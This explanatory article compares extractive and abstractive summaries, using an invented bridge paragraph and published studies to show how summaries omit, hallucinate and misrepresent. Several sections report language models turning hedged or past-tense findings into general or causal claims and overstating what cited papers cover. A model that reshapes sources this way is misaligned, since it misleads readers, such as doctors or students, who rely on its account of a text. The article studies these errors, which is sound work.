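# Abstractive and extractive summaries as reading aids: how they change meaning and how readers recover from their errors

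## What are abstractive and extractive summaries, and how do people read with them?

A summary is a short text that stands for a longer one, called the source. An extractive summary consists only of sentences or fragments copied from the source. An abstractive summary consists of new sentences, so it can contain words that are not in the source. The earliest summarization programs, in the 1950s, picked out whole sentences, and for a long time this was the more accurate and coherent method. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made abstractive summaries effective and popular. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024) give this history in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, which introduces a display that keeps the full text on the page and greys out its less important words.

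This invented paragraph will serve as a source text:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge to cyclists until October. Engineers had found rust in two of the bridge's six supports in May. They judged the bridge safe for people on foot, provided that no more than thirty cross at once. Repairs will cost £240,000, and the county has offered to pay half if work begins before the end of August. Two councillors voted against the closure because the detour along the main road has no cycle lane.

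An extractive summary might keep the first and fourth sentences:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge to cyclists until October. Repairs will cost £240,000, and the county has offered to pay half if work begins before the end of August.

An abstractive summary might read:

> Cyclists cannot use the Mill Lane footbridge until October because of rust, and the county may pay half of the £240,000 repair bill.

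The abstractive version is shorter (23 words against 36) and still mentions the rust, which the extract leaves out. Extracts are hard to keep concise because they copy each sentence whole. However, the abstractive version gives rust as the reason for the closure. Almost any reader would infer this, but the source paragraph never states the council's reason.

### From copying to free writing

Summaries range from copied to freely written, and one way to place a summary in that range is to measure how much of its wording is new. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, measures the share of runs of consecutive words that do not occur in the source. The larger the share, the more abstractive the summary. In the abstractive bridge summary, 14 of the 22 two-word runs are new, while none of those inside the extract's sentences are. *Not too long do read*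 found more new wording in summaries by human writers than in those of any language model it tested. Among the models, Llama 4 and gpt-oss copied less than Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. A summary from a language model may therefore be much more extractive than it looks.

Counting words can miss a change in meaning. Adding "not" before "to close" in the first sentence of the bridge paragraph creates only two new word pairs but reverses the council's decision. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses logic to define five points on the range. The definitions were meant for systems that answer questions and cite quotes from web pages, but they also apply to summaries. For a sentence *u* of the output and the set *Q* of source quotes behind it, *Q* ⇒ *u* means that *u* is true whenever *Q* is, and *Q* ⇔ *u* means that the reverse also holds.

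| Point | Relation of source to output | Example from the bridge paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Identical: *u* = *Q* | They judged the bridge safe for people on foot, provided that no more than thirty cross at once. |
| Quotation | Equivalent: *Q* ⇔ *u*, with the quotes word for word inside *u* | The engineers "judged the bridge safe for people on foot, provided that no more than thirty cross at once". |
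| Paraphrase | Equivalent: *Q* ⇔ *u*, in new words | In the engineers' view, pedestrians can cross safely as long as there are never more than thirty at a time. |
| Entailed text | Source implies output: *Q* ⇒ *u* | In the engineers' view, a few pedestrians at a time can cross safely. |
| Free abstraction | Output may exceed source: *Q* implies only the cited part of *u* | In the engineers' view, a few pedestrians at a time can cross safely, which is usual for a bridge of this age. |

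A true paraphrase keeps everything in the original, so it cannot be much shorter. One test question in Worledge and colleagues was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer strung together nine quotations, many of them about how to use the meter, and the answer could shrink, to four sentences, only from the entailed point of the range onwards. Another question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers listed facts about the two directors and left the comparison to the reader, while the entailed answer began with "No". For reasons like these, answers become more useful along the range, but readers also take longer to check a sentence the more it departs from its quotes.

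Each of the five points sets a requirement, and a text written to meet one can fail to do so. GPT-4 wrote the examples for that study. Its "paraphrase" of a quote that calls a man an Argentine film director and screenplay writer describes him as "recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema", which adds a claim about his reputation. Its "entailed" explanation of the Episcopal Church for a third-grader turns an emphasis on shared authority into people who "work together to make sure everyone agrees", though people can share authority and still disagree a great deal.

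Sentence compression, which shortens a sentence by deleting words without adding or changing any, belongs near the extractive end. It could reduce the first bridge sentence to "The council voted to close the footbridge to cyclists." It could also reduce the third to "They judged the bridge safe for people on foot", which is grammatical but wrong, since the engineers judged it safe only for thirty people or fewer. Deleting words usually weakens a claim, but deleting a condition strengthens it, so the source no longer implies the result even though every word is copied from it.

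### Why a summary loses information

Gu and colleagues point out that any summary loses information unless the source repeats itself, however a program makes the summary. If no part of a text can be worked out from the rest, a reader who has only the summary cannot recover what it leaves out. Clever rewording does not prevent this loss, because there are fewer short texts than long ones. Several different sources must therefore share a summary, and the reader cannot tell which of them it came from.

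Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, turn this counting argument into a theorem. Their rate *R* is the length of the summary as a share of the source's length. Their distortion *D* is the average of a penalty *d*(*s*, *t*) that scores how badly a summary *s* represents a text *t*. With an alphabet of |*A*| letters, a text of length ℓ has at most |*A*|^(*R*ℓ) possible summaries at rate *R*, which caps how much a summary can reveal about its source. The lower limit on length is then

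$$R_S(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[d(S,T)] \le D} \frac{1}{\bar{L}}\, I(S;T \mid \ell(T))$$

where *I* is the mutual information between summary and text (how much the one reveals about the other) once the text's length is known, and L̄ is the average text length. No summariser whose average distortion is *D* or less can work at a rate below *R*<sub>S</sub>(*D*), apart from a small correction if its summaries vary in length for sources of equal length.

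In their toy case, the only texts are 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, all equally likely, and a table fixes the penalty for each pairing of text and summary. The best one-letter summaries have an average penalty of 0.75. Two letters bring it down to 0.25, and three bring it to zero. A summary shorter than the text can be perfect here only because the texts are redundant, as only four of the sixteen possible strings of four zeros and ones ever occur. The second letter reduces the penalty more than the third does. This pattern holds in general because the limit curve is convex, so the closer a summary comes to losing nothing, the more length it needs for each further reduction in penalty.

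In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) use a penalty closer to what a reader would care about than a penalty table for strings of zeros. They derive *N* questions from the source, count the *k* questions that someone can still answer from the summary, and define the distortion as *N* − *k*. The bridge paragraph answers at least twelve such questions: the day of the vote, who is barred and until when, the month of the inspection, how many supports had rust and out of how many, the limit on pedestrians, the cost, the county's share and its deadline, and the number of councillors against and their reason. The extract above keeps six of the answers and the abstractive summary keeps four.

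Gong and colleagues had language models summarise long passages at increasing lengths. One model then wrote questions, and another answered them using the summaries. Small models did about as well as large ones when the summaries were under about 300 words, but they made little use of the extra room above 500 words. Some longer summaries supported fewer correct answers than shorter ones, possibly because they contained contradictions or invented material. The scores measure how well a program can use a summary, and a person might do better or worse.

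### How meaning changes, and what to call the errors

Summaries can mislead readers as well as leave out information. Gu and colleagues describe two ways either kind of summary can change the meaning. The system may misinterpret its input. For example, a program that read "close to cyclists" as a full closure would tell pedestrians to stay away. The output may also carry a meaning that nobody intended, even if the system misread nothing. If an extract keeps only the first and third sentences of the bridge paragraph, "They judged the bridge safe" follows a sentence about the council, and the engineers' finding seems to be the councillors' opinion.

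The resulting errors come in three types. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, so which losses count depends on the reader. Both bridge summaries drop the limit of thirty, which hardly matters to a cyclist but matters a lot to a teacher with a class of forty. Readers cannot detect an omission from the summary alone. Gu and colleagues compare it to a genuine message lost to a spam filter, which nobody can discover by looking at the inbox. A hallucination adds something the source does not contain, such as the remark above about bridges of this age. A misrepresentation changes the meaning, through rewording or selection, more than the reader would accept if they knew.

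A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. If the engineers were wrong about the rust, a faithful summary repeats their mistake. There is more disagreement about true information that the source doesn't contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, a year the article never mentions. They count this as a hallucination, but regard such additions as acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, and note that researchers have not reached a consensus. The same summary also calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Someone who has not read the article can't tell which addition is correct, which is a reason to call both hallucinations.

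The line between hallucination and misrepresentation is less clear. Another model's summary of that article contained "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article describes Khan only as Labour's candidate. Maynez and colleagues classify this as a hallucination built from the article's own material, though one could equally call it a misrepresentation of Khan.

Entailment is a more precise test of faithfulness. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. The source doesn't entail "because of rust" in the abstractive bridge summary, since the council might have had some other reason. Research on language processing usually uses a looser definition, which requires only that a typical reader of the source would think the statement is most likely true. "Because of rust" meets that definition. Maynez and colleagues found that the results of automatic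 entailment tests correlated better with human judgements of faithfulness than scores based on overlap with a reference summary did.

Even the strict version accepts some bad summaries. "Two councillors voted against closing the footbridge to cyclists" is true whenever the paragraph is, but a reader who saw only that sentence might well conclude that the bridge stayed open. Summaries with omissions can pass too, because an entailment test checks only what the summary contains.

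### Before, beside, after, instead

How much an error in a summary matters depends on what the reader does with the source. A summary read beforehand helps someone decide whether to read the source and which parts. *Marvista* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a news-reading tool that uses an extractive summary for this. The reader sets a time budget, and the program highlights the most representative sentences that fit, assuming a reading speed of 150 words per minute. With four minutes for a 1,500-word article, it highlights at most about 600 words and leaves the rest of the text on the page. The reader can also choose from a list of machine-written questions and see the sentences that answer them.

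Other tools put summaries beside the text. Gu and colleagues describe Paper Plain, which adds an abstractive summary to each section of a medical paper for readers without medical training. *TreeReader* (2025) presents an academic paper as a hierarchy of sections, each with its own summary. Readers can hover over the end of a key point to see its source reference. The model summarises each higher-level section from the summaries of its subsections, which keeps the input short, but information is lost at each level up the hierarchy.

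Readers can also use a summary to review an article after reading it. Marvista writes an abstractive summary at this point, weighted by the time the reader spent on each paragraph and by their notes and highlights. Someone who returns to the article later can go straight to this summary as a reminder. Readers who have already read the article have some chance of catching a mistake from memory. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, 17 people used Marvista on science and technology articles of their choice and found it better suited to looking for information than to casual reading. The study did not measure comprehension.

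The fourth use is as a substitute, where the reader never opens the source and so can't use it to correct the summary. Koloveas, Vergoulis and colleagues (2025), in *InsightGUIDE*, worry that the long summaries from existing tools encourage this, so they designed an assistant that gives short notes as a map of a scientific paper. Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, lists summarising articles among the most common uses of generative AI in a survey of 1,041 undergraduates.

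More people probably see AI summaries in web search than anywhere else. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. The survey does not show how many read only the summary. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives a rough indication for news. Across 45 markets, 34% of the people who get news from chatbots use them to summarise it. In the 27 markets with a question about clicking through, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often went on to the original source. By their own account, about half of these users, perhaps more, do not regularly look at the article behind the answer.

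## How does a summary written in new words change the meaning?

People who read only a summary depend on its wording. A program that writes new sentences has to choose a subject, verb, tense and degree of certainty for each one, and any of these can differ from the source.

### Small changes to single sentences

The bluntest change puts the wrong person or thing into a sentence. "Engineers had found rust in two of the bridge's six supports" might become "The council found rust in the bridge". Real cases can be harder to spot. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, describe a Google search for how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. The machine-written answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35 and named the website they came from. On that site the rates apply only to women who used assisted reproduction, where clinics often transfer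 more than one embryo. The program copied the numbers correctly and attached them to the wrong group of women. (An extracted answer further down the results page had the same fault, so new wording wasn't essential to it.)

A summary can also describe the right people but turn an association into a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected summaries of scientific abstracts from ten language models for *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This wording means that the healthy choices cause the lower risk, but the association in the abstract could exist even if they had no effect, for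 instance if the women who made them also had better doctors.

A summary that drops a "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Two councillors in the bridge paragraph objected "because the detour along the main road has no cycle lane", and a careless summary could have them objecting because of the cycle lane on the main road. Outright contradictions like this seem to be rare. In *SciZoom* (2026), a test of scientific summarisation at several lengths, every model's shortest summaries contradicted the abstract in fewer than 0.4% of cases.

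Lost exceptions and limits are a bigger worry, because the shortened sentence doesn't contradict the source. An abstract about the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that either of two once-weekly doses beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, "without an effect on BMI" (body mass index). LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on BMI.

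Hedges such as "may" and "suggests" are just as easy to lose. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a radiology report that lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible cause of a widened space behind the breastbone. The small model Qwen3 paraphrased the sentence to present the disease as the definite cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might treat the wrong condition.

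A summary can also change the meaning by changing the tense. In an abstract about genital herpes, shedding of the virus "was frequent" after a first infection, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary it "is common". The present tense turns a finding about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. This matters more when a study finds no significant difference. In one trial, caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind. According to ChatGPT's summary, the results suggest that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which makes one trial's failure to detect a difference into a general reassurance.

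Some summaries add advice that the source did not give. One abstract ended by "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people with heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them. The abstract already leaned towards advice, but it did not rank the diet above others. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tests models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, leading models put recommendations into the section that should only describe the problem.

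In legal text, replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the meaning. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, based on interviews with 22 legal professionals, mention "will" and "shall" as an example of a subtle rewording with serious consequences. "The tenant shall repair the roof" conventionally places a duty on the tenant, while "The tenant will repair the roof" can be read as a prediction. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, found that AI-generated text contains "should" and "have to" less often than human text does. But they studied stories, essays and answers rather than summaries, and did not count "shall", so their results don't show how often summaries swap "shall" and "will".

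### Counting the broadened claims

Peters and Chin-Yee measured three of these changes. They began in January 2024 with four widely used models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2) and added six newer ones in March 2025. The models wrote 4,900 summaries, 4,300 from 200 abstracts and 600 from full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from general science journals such as *Nature*.

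Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained a generic, a result stated in the present tense, or a recommendation to act, and as "restricted" if they contained none of these. A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%" ("parental warmth is protective"). A third coder, who did not know which texts came from machines, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coders compared the conclusions with the source text and did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

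Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did for each of three requests. The plain request asked only for a summary. The second also told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third also told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
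| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The best-known result is that the worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Each percentage is the number of generalised summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already general, so DeepSeek's 26 is 46 less 20 and LLaMA 3.3's 73 is 93 less 20. Comparing each summary with its own abstract gives nearly the same range, 29 to 73%. Six of the ten models, all except GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models, broadened claims significantly more often than the abstracts did.

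Peters and Chin-Yee compared the machine summaries of full articles with the short summaries that specialists write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the result as nearly five times as likely, and the news coverage repeated this, but an odds ratio exaggerates a difference in likelihood when the event is common. If 20 in 100 human summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55 in 100 machine summaries were, which is less than three times as many. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so the result does not extend to Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

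Asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion in summaries of abstracts by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's figure rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the models showed something like the "ironic rebound" that psychologists find in people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they stress that this is untested. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero cut the odds by 76%.

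Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this for LLaMA, which went from 51 to 89, and for ChatGPT-4o, which did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The Claude counts rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40, although none of the three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. One proposed cause is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, models will learn to write them.

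### How far this holds for 2026 models

The closest tests of 2026 models measure related errors but do not repeat this coding. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences, then used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did, although the people agreed with one another only weakly.

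When asked to report a scientific finding as news, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%. Gemini 3.5 Flash made half of all the sentences more certain, whereas GPT-5.4 strengthened 15% and weakened 31%. Published news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, but the comparison is rough because journalists had other aims and more context. On whole abstracts, five mostly smaller models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims. They increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it, but Belem and colleagues had validated their judging method less thoroughly for long texts.

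Belem and colleagues' results conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestions to avoid accuracy prompts and set the temperature to zero. Using the same five models, Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve the certainty of the original. Together these instructions cut the share of altered sentences in the news task from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency to overstate, and a large share of sentences still changed. Setting the temperature to zero made the distortion worse.

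Some of the conflict must come from differences in what each team measured. LLaMA 3.3 had the worst result in the 2025 table, yet it raised and lowered the certainty of scientific sentences about equally often. A model can change "was" to "is" without expressing more certainty. Still, advising people never to ask for accuracy no longer seems right. A request that names what the model must keep, such as the hedges, looks more promising than a general warning against mistakes.

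Repeated rewriting can change the meaning further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own paraphrases of radiology findings, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In scientific sentences, nearly all of the change came in the first round. This is more encouraging for tools such as TreeReader, which builds its summaries of academic papers from other summaries.

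The newest evidence comes from a related task. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and current Claude models, whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 main questions came from newly accepted papers, so they were open. In 43 cases, an answer described a cited paper as covering all of the question or all but one core part of it, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. This suggests that the models can often recognise a paper's limits but still overstate what it covers when writing an answer. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

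Overstatement has therefore continued in models newer than those of 2025, at rates that depend heavily on the model and the task. The 73% rate is for LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt, in March 2025. Writers often leave out such limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts generalise from a particular model to AI as a whole. Utrecht University announced Peters and Chin-Yee's results under the headline *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which the study's own coding would class as generalised because it is in the present tense.

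### When readers take more from the same words

A summary can also mislead while staying close to its source. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals in the 2025 study, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion. A summary that kept their wording would be faithful, but readers might still interpret the claim more broadly than the researchers meant.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how the wording of a scientific conclusion affects readers' judgments of it, using 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each participant saw six as generics ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants rated, on five-point scales, how broadly each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they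 were to follow it up. They were 192 laypeople (with a bachelor's degree at most) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

Overall, people and models rated generics as broader than past-tense claims (by 0.36 points) and hedged claims (by 0.30). Psychologists rated the generics as less broad than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69. The gaps between groups of people are modest, at half a point or less, but they suggest that scientists writing for the public may underestimate how broadly readers interpret generics.

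Scientists might simply read a generic as shorthand, with "in the people we studied" understood. If so, a generic and its past-tense version should mean much the same to them. The ratings point the other way, because psychologists and biomedical researchers lowered their estimates of breadth more sharply than laypeople did when a generic became a past-tense claim. Experts from unrelated fields rated generics much as laypeople did, so knowledge of the field seems to matter more than having a higher degree. (The group was small, however.)

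Peters and Chin-Yee had suggested that developers make their systems report results in the past tense. But laypeople took past-tense claims to be nearly as broad as generics, so this change would probably protect specialists better than the public.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 26 of its 50 answers, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. A preference like this may help explain why generics are so common in machine summaries.

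Of the 192 laypeople in this study, 179 had a bachelor's degree. Participants also saw each sentence by itself. A high rating for breadth may partly reflect how broad a sentence sounds rather than a belief that the finding applies to everyone.

### Whether a broad claim is an error at all

The models may only have been doing what summaries normally do, since a short text has little room for qualifications. Grawitch argues this in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the 2025 study, and objects that the study's coding catches every broadened claim but does not distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts in leading medical journals are deliberately cautious, the Discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Any summary that interprets will therefore look mistaken when compared with the most cautious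 part of a paper. Grawitch also tried the three prompts on the study itself, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the effect, but admits that a test on one article is anecdotal.

Some of the published examples support the objection. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer in adults with obesity. In DeepSeek's summary, the study concluded that such surgery "is associated with" less cancer. The summary kept the cautious verb and attributed the claim to the study, but it was still counted as an overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics are sometimes warranted and can make science easier to understand.

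They reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants what is in that text, so any broadening is a fault even if the broader claim is true. Peters raised a practical concern in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, saying that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until someone realises that the meaning has changed. Neither reply fully answers Grawitch's point, since people may well want some interpretation when they ask for a summary.

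The human summaries are better evidence that a writer can be brief without broadening the claims. The specialists at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to be brief, and their summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions. They were writing for doctors, however, and a university press office might do worse.

It is also unclear how cautious abstracts are. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open model from OpenAI rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, the opposite of what Grawitch assumes. If that holds for medical papers, the standard behind the 26 to 73% was lenient. But the ratings came from one model, and Grawitch's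 main example was the social sciences, where Thelwall did not find this pattern.

The papers that summaries are checked against may also be changing. *SciZoom* found 22.8% less hedging language in papers from the ChatGPT era than in earlier ones, while assertive language stayed about the same. This fits with researchers using language models to help write their papers, but doesn't prove it. A summary could match such a paper exactly and still lack caution that an author would once have included.

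The objection is strongest where only the tense changed, as in the surgery example, which probably harms nobody. It is much weaker for the dulaglutide summary, which the coding counts the same way, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know that the trial's conclusion covered 26 weeks and that the drug had no effect on BMI.

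## How can a summary made of the source's own sentences mislead?

Copying whole sentences prevents most of the changes that rewording can cause. Tenses and hedges stay the same, and the summary can't add an invented cause. But a sentence in an article usually depends on the sentences around it, through words such as "they", "that" and "but", and an extract puts it next to different sentences or on its own. The errors therefore tend to be in how the sentences connect.

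In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) sorted these errors into five types. Coreference means that several expressions stand for the same thing, as "engineers" and "they" do in the bridge paragraph. Discourse here means the connections between statements, often marked by words like "but" and "also". The last column shows how common each type of error was in 1,600 extractive summaries.

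| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "they" or "that" stands for something different in the summary than in the source | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has nothing to stand for, or could stand for several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a fragment of a sentence attaches to the wrong neighbour and suggests a false connection | 1.1% |
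| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a fragment lacks the neighbour it needs | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

### How fragments of one article combine

A CNN article about Mount Everest begins by reporting that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail. It continues: "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence starts with "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. Later, the article reports that more than 200 climbers have died attempting the peak and that earlier expeditions have also tried to clean it up.

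One program kept the opening sentence and the one that starts with "That's why", but dropped the two sentences about trash. In its extract, the soldiers are going to clean the mountain because most climbers never reach the top. This error is incorrect coreference, because "that" now refers to the wrong fact.

Another program, which extracted pieces smaller than a sentence, placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". This is incorrect discourse, because the climbers seem to have died collecting rubbish. The same extract also has incomplete coreference, because it opens with "That's why" and never gives the reason. A third program's extract opens with "But they do leave their trash", so a reader has to guess who "they" are and what the "but" contrasts with.

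An extract can also mislead by leaving something out, even when its references and connections are clear. CNN covered a steak-eating contest in which teams of football players and professional wrestlers lost to one 124-pound woman, Molly Schuyler. An extract of the story kept the sentence about the hulking football players and wrestlers, the remark that the contest "wasn't even close" and the total of more than 13 pounds of steak. It left out Schuyler, so the men appear to have won.

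Copying only part of a sentence carries some of the same risks as rewording it. An article about the Busby family's newborn quintuplets explained that early reports had called the girls the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, but that a reader had then found an earlier set, born in Texas in 1959. One extract contained only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang, Wan and Bansal class this as incomplete discourse because the fragment omits "born in the U.S." It also omits the attribution to early reports and the later correction. The fragment is false by itself, which is an exception to their rule that extracts mislead only through the way the copied pieces are combined.

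### What the 30% figure covers

Zhang, Wan and Bansal ran 16 extractive programs on 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Four people (two of the researchers and two computer science undergraduates) spent about three months checking the results. Two of them labelled each summary separately, then worked together to resolve their disagreements about coreference and discourse. They found at least one problem in 484 of the 1,600 summaries, or 30.3%. The shares in the table add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems.

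Most of those problems are milder than "unfaithful" suggests. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce a summary that the source does not entail, and they affected at most 81 summaries, about 5%. Incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse more often confuse readers than misinform them. In one example, "its website" follows a sentence that mentions both a utilities regulator and a gas company, and "its" could refer to either. The 4.9% figure for other misleading information is conservative because it counts only the 79 summaries that both checkers found misleading. At least one checker found 149 summaries misleading in this way.

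The program that took the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, 5 in 100 summaries. Journalists tend to put the context at the top, and consecutive sentences have nothing missing between them. The two worst were "oracle" programs, which pick the extract that shares the most wording with a human-written summary. Researchers use them only for comparison, because they need that summary to work. The oracle that picked sentences had 63 problems in 100 summaries, and the one that picked fragments had 104. An extract can therefore match a good summary closely in wording and still garble the article. The two oracles account for 167 of the 578 problems in the study, so the 30.3% probably overstates how often readers would have met problems in summaries from the other 14 programs.

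These programs came before today's chatbots, so the study is best read as a record of that period. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite earlier research in which the source did not entail about 30% of abstractive summaries from the same news collection. The comparable figure for their extracts is 5%, so copying was then much safer than rewriting. The problems also occurred outside news, with nine found in 23 oracle extracts from medical papers.

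### Why automatic checks missed the errors

Zhang, Wan and Bansal also tried five automatic measures of summary quality, four of which researchers had used to check faithfulness. Four of the five had correlations below 0.2 with the human judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best, BERTScore, reached 0.37. One reason for the low correlations is that the checks treated copied sentences as faithful. FactCC, for example, was trained on examples in which any sentence copied from the source was labeled faithful. A check that compares one sentence at a time with the source also can't find an error that comes only from how two sentences fit together.

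Their own measure, ExtEval, checks for such faults directly. Software groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, separately in the article and the summary. ExtEval flags the summary if a word like "they" belongs to a different group than it did in the article, or if the summary introduces something with a pronoun when the article had named it earlier. It also searches for words like "but" whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and compares the emotional tone of the two texts.

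ExtEval's correlation with the human judgments was 0.54. It flagged 32 cases of incorrect coreference, 28 of them correctly, but missed more than half of the real cases. The researchers had drawn its word lists from the same summaries they tested it on, which probably improved its results. On summaries by four extractive systems from another collection, its correlation with expert ratings was only 0.10. None of the measures, including ExtEval, had a correlation above 0.14 with misleading selection, the type of error in the steak-contest summary.

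Misleading selection is still hard for programs to diagnose. *RCMN* (2026) tests models on misleading public messages that combine text with other media. The models could often infer how readers would interpret a message and what its sender intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it omitted information or changed the context. However, the test gave them only the claim and some context, while a program that checks a summary would normally have the whole source.

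### When one unbroken excerpt misleads

Taking several sentences in a row worked well for news but may not elsewhere. In the search about twins and the mother's age, Glassman and colleagues also examined the extracted answer below the machine-written one. Under the question "How common are twins by maternal age?", Google showed a list of percentages for women over 35, copied exactly as a single passage from the pregnancy website BabyCenter.

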